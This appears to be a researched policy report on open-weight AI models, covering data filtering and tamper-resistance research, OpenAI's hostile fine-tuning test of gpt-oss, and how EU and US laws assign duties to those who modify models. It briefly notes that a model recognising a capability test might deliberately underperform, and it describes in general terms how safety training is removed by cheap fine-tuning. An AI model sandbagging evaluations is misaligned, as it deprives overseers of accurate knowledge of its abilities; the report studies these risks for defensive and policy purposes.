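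Later work found that such claims were too optimistic. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024) warned against relying too much on these methods in their current state. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparisons, partly because two outside evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues conclude that the best result in the field to survive outside testing is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning, although the inventors of defences often report much more. Durable defences are difficult partly because a developer must choose which attacks to train against before release, while attackers can keep trying new ones for as long as copies of the weights exist.

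### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning weapons-relevant biology at all. They tested for that knowledge with questions about harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind.

The filter had up to two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a keyword list, and about 92 per cent of the pre-training documents passed because they contained fewer than two. A small classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to keep. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

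The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which would cost about $5,200 at $1.80 an hour per chip. The cost rises with the amount of text, so filtering the example model's 15 trillion tokens in the same way would cost about $140,000. That is far more than the compute for a round of safety fine-tuning costs, but less than 2 per cent of the cost of the $9 million training run.

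The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions that gave no list of possible answers to compare, they did no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose only protection was added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left the filtered models just as ignorant of the subject, but it quickly disabled the other defences. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, and could disable those other defences by accident.

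Still, 305 million tokens is a small amount, less than a tenth of one per cent of the number used to pre-train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50. Fine-tuning the example model on the same number of tokens would cost about $180 in compute.

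An attacker may find it harder to get the right data than to pay for the compute. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests. They think a good dataset might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that a truly dangerous one would be even harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. If the difficulty of getting data is the main protection, the protection is much weaker for subjects on which good data are easy to find.

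Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly on the questions alone but well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web might find such information itself. The researchers point out that a person could search too, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the model understands the results much better than the person does. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without the background knowledge uses search results as well as one that has it.

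Circuit breaking reduced this problem by training the model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal activations. This makes the model bad at using information on that subject, even when it is in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than either did alone. However, an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information defeated every combination the researchers tried.

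Filtering seems to work only for specialised knowledge. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts about viruses come from a small set of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any text. If so, filtering would do little to prevent faults such as deception and blackmail.

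### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

Filtering whole documents out of the training data removes useful text along with the dangerous parts, and misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, medical ability fell to that of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents reduced it only to the level of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

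The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This eases the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to know when to refuse.

The factor of 7,000 describes how much knowledge is missing, not how hard it is to restore. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured both for models that predict protein sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and biologists use them to design proteins. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. As in Rathi and Radford's work, larger models lost more ability. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The researchers already had the removed data,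 so obtaining it was not an obstacle. They conclude that someone with modest computing resources and relevant data can undo filtering.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed text to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents that the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as accurately as the unfiltered model.

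| Protection | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pre-training | 390,000 | 470,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

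For the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as much compute after suppression as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after pre-training showed no such growth. Yet fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3×10^16 FLOP, which costs roughly one cent at the price used for the example model. The result is promising mainly because of the trend with size, but nobody has tested that trend on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

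The token counts also depend heavily on what researchers measure. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Even after much longer attacks, though, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and judged them by their answers to questions, so their 305 million tokens and the 100,000 in the table measure different things.

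Any method that removes virology knowledge from a model also takes it away from vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to avoid this by storing each sensitive subject in its own small module within the model. During pre-training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Deleting the module then removes most of the model's ability in virology. A developer could publish the weights without the module and host the complete model for approved scientists.

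In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, this method worked about as well as filtering. It also produced five versions of a model in a single training run, whereas filtering would have required five runs. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on, and the researchers expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the ability.

### What OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss

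If safeguards inside the weights may fail, a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the misuse test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before its release. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It then played the attacker, using its own best reinforcement learning methods.

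The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practiced on security competitions.

They compared these versions with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, a level that in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It also fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, it did worse than o3, which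 was well below the "High" level.

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish.

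The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same hostile training. But judging each release against earlier ones can miss growing risk because, as Tse and colleagues warn, small increases can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable on its own. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem by using a fixed standard, though it relies on OpenAI having set that standard well and judged o3 correctly.

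The study also gives a reason to doubt that weak data filtering works. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training data. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, after training both to stop refusing. They did about equally well in biology. A model trained on half the papers on a subject can apparently still learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them.

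Few developers have published tests like these. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes such testing as uncommon. Cost can't be the whole explanation, since a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford a much smaller fine-tuning run. A developer may prefer not to learn, or not to publish, that its model is dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI's favourable result is weak evidence about newer models, which are much more capable before any fine-tuning.

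### What hosts and developers can still do

Many people use open-weight models through a host instead of downloading them. The host can filter their requests, check who they are and close their accounts, just as a developer can with its own closed model. Developers can also publish safeguard models for others to run, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Tse and colleagues think such models help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give deployers a starting point for their own protections. A determined attacker can still download an open model's weights and run it without the safeguard model.

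Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can remove dangerous versions or ask people to identify themselves before downloading. These controls have gaps, because people who publish altered versions don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use, and the sites struggle to find models that break their rules. A site also can't recall copies people already have.

A developer has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights, so it can release the model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with Tse and the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in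 their own systems, and lets the developer withhold the weights if early users discover something alarming.

### The case for publishing the weights

Open release has large benefits, including some for safety. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and outsiders can check a developer's claims much more thoroughly with access to the weights. Most methods for making models resist tampering exist because researchers could experiment freely on open models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so that others could study how missing knowledge shows up inside a model.

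Open weights also let companies and governments avoid depending on a single supplier. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no developer can withdraw the model, raise its price or change its behaviour overnight. People can adapt open-weight models to languages that large companies neglect, and security teams can use them to look for flaws in their own software. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

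*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem. Its main evidence is that researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. This shows that keeping weights closed isn't enough to protect safety training. But a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data, keep its filters running on the altered model and cut off customers who abuse the service. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. The argument is a better reason to supervise fine-tuning services than to treat open and closed releases as equally risky.

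The cost of running a large model provides some protection. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing and skill. Ord has likewise argued that expensive inference reduces both the benefits and the risks of publishing weights. If a model needs a great deal of reasoning to do its best work, someone who downloads the weights may not be able to afford the computing it requires.

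The cost of running a model the size of the example model is a weak barrier to misuse. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on three H100 chips, which rent for $5.40 an hour in total. The barrier is higher for someone who needs very long reasoning many times, so it does more to prevent large-scale fraud or hacking than to stop one person who wants a few very good answers about a weapon.

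Extra inference doesn't always help an attacker. When OpenAI had the altered gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, the model's scores on two tests did not improve. But the protection from high costs is likely to shrink as inference gets cheaper, and attackers may well be able to afford abilities within a year that are too expensive for them now.

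## Who is responsible for an open-weight model once it has been changed?

Suppose a programmer downloads the example model, trains it to stop refusing requests and publishes the result under a new name, and a stranger uses that version to plan a cyberattack. The original developer, the programmer, the website that hosts the file and the stranger all contributed to the harm. AI laws place most of their duties on the original developer. Whether someone else takes over those duties depends mainly on how much compute that person used.

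### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. When a developer uploads its model to a repository such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the changed version, so the European Commission proposed a test in its guidelines. In principle, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

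For the example model, the threshold is 3×10^24 FLOP. Reaching it would mean training on another 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $3 million. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes 6×10^18 FLOP, 500,000 times less, and costs about $6. Ordinary safety training tends to fail within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, so the programmer can remove the model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold, possibly with fewer than 10 million tokens.

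The Commission has a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, for other general-purpose models. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but estimating the compute also requires the number of training tokens, so a developer that keeps that number secret can lower the threshold for everyone who modifies its model. For the example model, the fallback is one-ninetieth of the normal threshold, but still more than 5,000 times the compute needed for the programmer's change.

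The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold today and more to exceed it later. This reasoning suits changes that teach a model a lot of new material, but not the removal of safeguards, where a small amount of training can change how the model uses its existing capabilities.

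The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A regulator could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, regardless of the compute used, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But a modifier who relied on the FAQ would have a good defence.

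The Commission shifts duties to large-scale modifiers because, it argues, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including the cheap removal of safeguards, and allow for them in its own risk assessment. This division is sensible for a model in the systemic-risk category, but it leaves nobody with a duty to assess the risk of the example model, because the developer is below the threshold and the programmer isn't a provider.

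There also seems to be a gap for much larger changes. If a company spent about $2 million fine-tuning the example model with 2×10^24 FLOP, the changed model's total training compute would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the company would have used less than a third of the original compute, so it normally wouldn't become the provider. The original developer didn't make the change, and its own model remains below the threshold. The Commission could still use the broader test or its power to designate models, but it would first have to learn that the changed model existed.

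Even modifiers who cross the threshold have limited duties. They must document the change and the new training data, and their copyright policy and public summary need to cover only that data. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### What the open-source exemption lifts

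A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid several of the Act's lighter duties. It doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model, and if it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either subject.

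To qualify for the exemption, the provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to seek separate permission. A provider also loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own website and visitors have to watch advertisements.

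The exemption does not apply to models in the systemic-risk category. The Commission's reasons for the exemption are that open models support innovation and that publishing them already gives much of the transparency the lighter duties are meant to provide, but neither is a reason to skip a safety test.

The example model is just below the threshold, so publishing it under a suitable licence would reduce its developer's legal duties. It would also let people run the model without the developer's filters. This is an odd result, though the duties removed are mostly paperwork and wouldn't have stopped the programmer.

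A developer can include some safety terms in the licence without losing the exemption. The Commission accepts proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It also accepts reasonable identity checks on people who download the model. A licence could therefore forbid using the model to develop weapons. A ban on removing the safeguards would be less certain to qualify, because the Commission says that anyone must be free to alter the model, and the safety restrictions it accepts apply to uses rather than alterations.

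Such terms give the developer grounds to act against a company that breaks them, but they are of little use against an anonymous programmer and even less against someone who never read the licence.

### When the developer can't take the model back

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. A developer that hosts its own model can comply by switching it off, but one that has published the weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

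This makes the decision to publish much more important under the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as skilled as likely attackers, so a serious test before an open release would have to include removing the safeguards by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A filter that attackers can leave out should count for little in the developer's case that the release is safe.

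The Code also requires monitoring after release. The developer can't read conversations on other people's computers, but it can examine altered versions on public repositories and collect reports from hosts and researchers. It can then warn people or publish a safer version. A developer that would need to withdraw the model to keep its risk acceptable has a strong reason to host it rather than release its weights.

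The Commission expects developers that don't sign the Code to show how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. An open-weight developer therefore can't avoid the problem by declining to sign.

### California and New York

The American state laws clearly cover open releases by the original developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

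Before publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer in either state must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Their safety frameworks must also cover protection against theft, but only for unreleased weights.

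From 1 January 2027, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to deploy a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so it helps the state find the original developer but not the people who modify its models. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general was setting up a dedicated enforcement team.

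Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is probably outside both laws. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. This most naturally means that the modifier's own compute must exceed that amount. There is some doubt because the definition of a frontier model counts compute from later fine-tuning together with that of the original run. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advised companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat SB 53 as a priority. That is prudent for a large company, but the wording gives little support for applying the law to a programmer who spends a few dollars.

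An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. According to the EA Crux Project's *California SB 1047*, it would have covered fine-tuned versions of regulated models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill's final text covered them only if the fine-tuning also used at least 3×10^25 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature left the shutdown requirement out of SB 53.

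The table compares these lines with the 6×10^18 FLOP that the programmer used. Costs are at the rental price used for the example model.

| Rule for modifiers | Compute needed to reach it | Approximate cost | Multiple of the programmer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback for models outside the systemic-risk category | 3.3×10^22 FLOP | $33,000 | 5,600 |
| Compute test suggested by Williams and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 170,000 |
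| EU one-third rule, applied to the example model | 3×10^24 FLOP | $3 million | 500,000 |
| California's vetoed SB 1047 | 3×10^25 FLOP | $30 million | 5 million |
| California and New York, on the natural reading | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 17 million |

The American rules apply to models larger than the example model, and removing safeguards from those would take more compute. But for a model with ten times as many parameters, the programmer would still pay only about $60. Any plausible compute threshold low enough to cover this kind of change would also cover a great deal of harmless fine-tuning.

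If a modified model causes a disaster, the original developer may still have to report it. California and New York both require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk to which their release of the model materially contributed. California allows 15 days after discovery and New York 72 hours, but both allow only 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The lawmakers didn't specify whether a heavily altered copy still counts as one of the developer's models.

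The duty to report an incident is also separate from liability for the harm it causes. New York's RAISE Act penalizes failures such as missing reports, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. It expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and it gives victims no new right to sue. Other liability laws still apply.

### Who should answer for the change?

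The best argument for holding the original developer responsible is that its decision to release the weights is the last one anyone can regulate effectively. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *Our position on open-weights models* that published weights are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, to work.

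Anthropic sells closed models that compete with its rivals' open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warn that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competition. This objection matters when lawmakers decide which models to test. It is less persuasive against testing itself, since Amodei's proposal also covers closed models and exempts less capable ones. An open model would still face a harder test if evaluators tried to remove its safeguards, but that reflects a difference in what its users can do.

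Many companies oppose early restrictions on open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by 25 organisations including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix more faults than one company. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

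Amodei disputes the claim about defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker might use a model to make a dangerous virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Nvidia and its co-signatories base most of their comparison on software, where a defender can often repair a flaw as soon as somebody finds it. Both arguments may be right in their own fields, which is a reason to test models separately for each kind of harm. The letter doesn't settle who should be responsible when a modified model causes damage.

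The modifier is the obvious candidate for responsibility when the change itself creates the danger. The programmer knew what the training was for, while the original developer may never have heard of the new version. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticised the Californian and New York bills for focusing on large developers and overlooking downstream deployers who can make a model less safe by modifying it. Williams and colleagues would regulate a small group of modifiers, including those who knowingly and significantly weaken a regulated model's safeguards. A rule based on what the modifier knew fits the $6 change much better than any compute threshold. But it works only against people a regulator can identify, which is a serious problem because, as the signatories admit, altered versions are hard to trace.

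Hosts are easier to find than an anonymous programmer. A cloud company could stop serving the programmer's version, and a repository could remove it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A host may not know that a model is dangerous, so the case for giving hosts duties rests on their power to act rather than on blame. That case fails when people run the model on their own machines.

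Others would focus on the final user. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that American states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the national market to Congress. Its constitutional argument is that state rules on developers can impose costs far beyond the state that passed them. The article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that later signed the open-weights letter. The approach also has a simple moral argument behind it, since the stranger chose to plan the attack and most people who use the same model do no harm.

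A business can be responsible for how it uses a model before anything goes wrong. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) advises organisations that adopt open-weight models to set up governance as they deploy them. An airline that ran the programmer's version without checking where it came from would deserve some of the blame for what its chatbot did.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, which would be a blunter way to control use. Amodei objects that stopping American businesses from using such models would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Punishing the attacker does target misuse, and it may be enough for fraud or harassment. But it is a poor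 substitute for testing before release when one attack could kill thousands of people, or when the attacker is in a country that won't prosecute.

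## What could regulators measure besides training compute?

The simplest change would be to keep counting training compute but lower the threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that in the state laws. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates objected for a different reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

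A lower threshold would cover more of the small models that become capable through long reasoning, but also many harmless ones. It would still not account for filters, and the example model, at 9×10^24 FLOP, would fall below it anyway. The other proposals change what the regulator measures.

### Adding inference to the total

Adding a model's total inference compute to its training compute would mostly measure popularity. The example service uses as much compute in 450 days as the training run did, and the model is no more capable at the end. A more sensible measure is the compute a model uses on one request. Since a given gain in ability tends to require multiplying the compute, the natural formula adds weighted logarithms:

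score = log₁₀(training compute) + w × log₁₀(compute per request ÷ ordinary compute per request)

The weight w is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of inference can replace. The estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson implies a weight between 0.5 and 1, and Ruiloba Portilla's figures imply 0.7 to 0.8. With ordinary inference, the example model scores 24.95. With a hundred times as much inference, it scores 25.95 if w is 0.5 and 26.95 if w is 1. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to a score of 26. Because nobody knows w well, the model could fall just below the threshold or almost a factor of ten above it.

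*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives some theoretical support for using logarithms. It treats reasoning as a search through a network of skills the model has learned, and its equations reproduce the straight-line relation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute found in experiments. But in this theory, the best way to use extra inference depends on the task's difficulty and the model's capability, so a single weight for all models and tasks is unlikely to be right. The formula also keeps rising after a real model's scores have levelled off.

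A combined measure has more support from researchers than from governments. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, cites Watson's proposal for a weighted framework in which inference is one of several drivers of capability.

A combined score would catch a small hosted model with a very large reasoning budget. It would be much harder to apply to users who add the inference themselves. Someone who uses 10,000 times the usual compute on one dangerous question uses 2×10^18 FLOP on the example model. The airline's chatbot uses the same amount in a day of answering passengers, so a regulator couldn't tell the two customers apart by total compute alone. A developer could report the longest reasoning setting it offers, but people running an open-weight model themselves aren't bound by that setting.

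The regulator would also have to decide which inference counts. If a developer samples eight answers to pick the safest, counting them all would penalise a safeguard, but exempting them would give developers a reason to describe ordinary sampling as safety work. The score would also remove the advantage that a training threshold gives to smaller models with longer, more readable reasoning.

### Capping post-training separately

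Regulators could instead measure the compute used in each stage of training separately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, proposed separate limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. It would also require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

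The treaty's limits are prohibitions, whereas the thresholds in current law only add duties. Nobody could train the example model under the treaty, because it takes nine times the overall limit. The lower cap matters most for existing models, since developers could otherwise keep making them more capable through reinforcement learning.

Safety training counts as post-training, so the cap would limit it too, but most published safety fine-tuning would fit easily. On the example model, 10^23 FLOP is enough to fine-tune on about 167 billion tokens. Anthropic's largest dataset for training against blackmail had 350 million tokens. Even if inspectors also counted the compute used to generate ten samples for each one kept, the developer could train on about 38 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the size of that dataset.

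Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster, because the model has to generate every attempt. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the example model's allowance covers 12.5 million attempts. That is plenty for a targeted correction, but training for reasoning, coding and safety would all share the allowance. Inspectors could apply the cap to each run separately, but a developer could then split a large run into smaller ones. If they applied it to the total instead, a developer that had used its allowance to make the model more useful would have nothing left to correct a fault discovered later. With an extra allowance for safety, developers could relabel other training as safety training, a problem the European Commission avoided by counting every update.

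The cap would also favour filters, because the compute they use is not post-training compute. A filter with an overhead of 1 per cent would use 10^23 FLOP in 500 days on the example service. The cap would not stop the programmer who removes a model's refusals with 6×10^18 FLOP, about one seventeen-thousandth of the limit. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring, could exceed the post-training cap in about five months.

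### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures the danger more directly. Testers give a model tasks in, say, virology or hacking, and if the model scores high enough, its developer takes on legal duties. This can catch a small model that reasons at length, provided the testers let it do so.

A Senate bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) in July defines a frontier model entirely by what it can do, without a compute figure. The definition covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. Including systems is useful because some abilities appear only when software runs a model many times or gives it tools. The phrase "could be modified" covers open-weight models whose safety training an attacker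 could remove.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a graded version, in which federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, then set the safeguards required at each level. The proposal is based on the American categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. A developer would know which safeguards a given test result required, which neither the EU Code nor Californian law specifies.

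The compute for such tests is affordable. Running a thousand tasks, each with 10,000 times the compute of an ordinary exchange, would cost about $2,000 on the example model. Paying experts to write the tasks and judge the answers would cost far more.

The harder problem is deciding which models to test. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit models above a compute threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would measure the capability of the models it covered, but models below the threshold would not have to be tested. Closing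 that gap by testing every model would mean testing well over a million on Hugging Face alone.

A definition based on capability also gives developers less warning than a compute threshold, because they find out what a model can do only after training it. Warner's phrase "could be modified" adds uncertainty, since enough training can teach almost any model almost anything. A workable rule would need to specify the attacker's budget and skills, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss-120b. Test results can also mislead, because a model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly.

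Two proposals from late 2026 would make testing part of the decision to release a model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model and rely on independent organisations to test it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

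The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could presumably include the inference used by AI agents that do research, which a training threshold mostly doesn't count unless it produces training data. The Act is the broadest of the federal proposals, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

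### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should identify large AI developers, for instance by how much they spend on research, and regulate how they behave. Besides the properties of a finished model, risk can come from weak security, the internal use of unreleased models, or a company's failure to act on its own tests. Under this approach, a company can't escape its duties by training a smaller model and making it reason for longer. A high spending threshold also spares small firms, which answers much of Sacks's objection.

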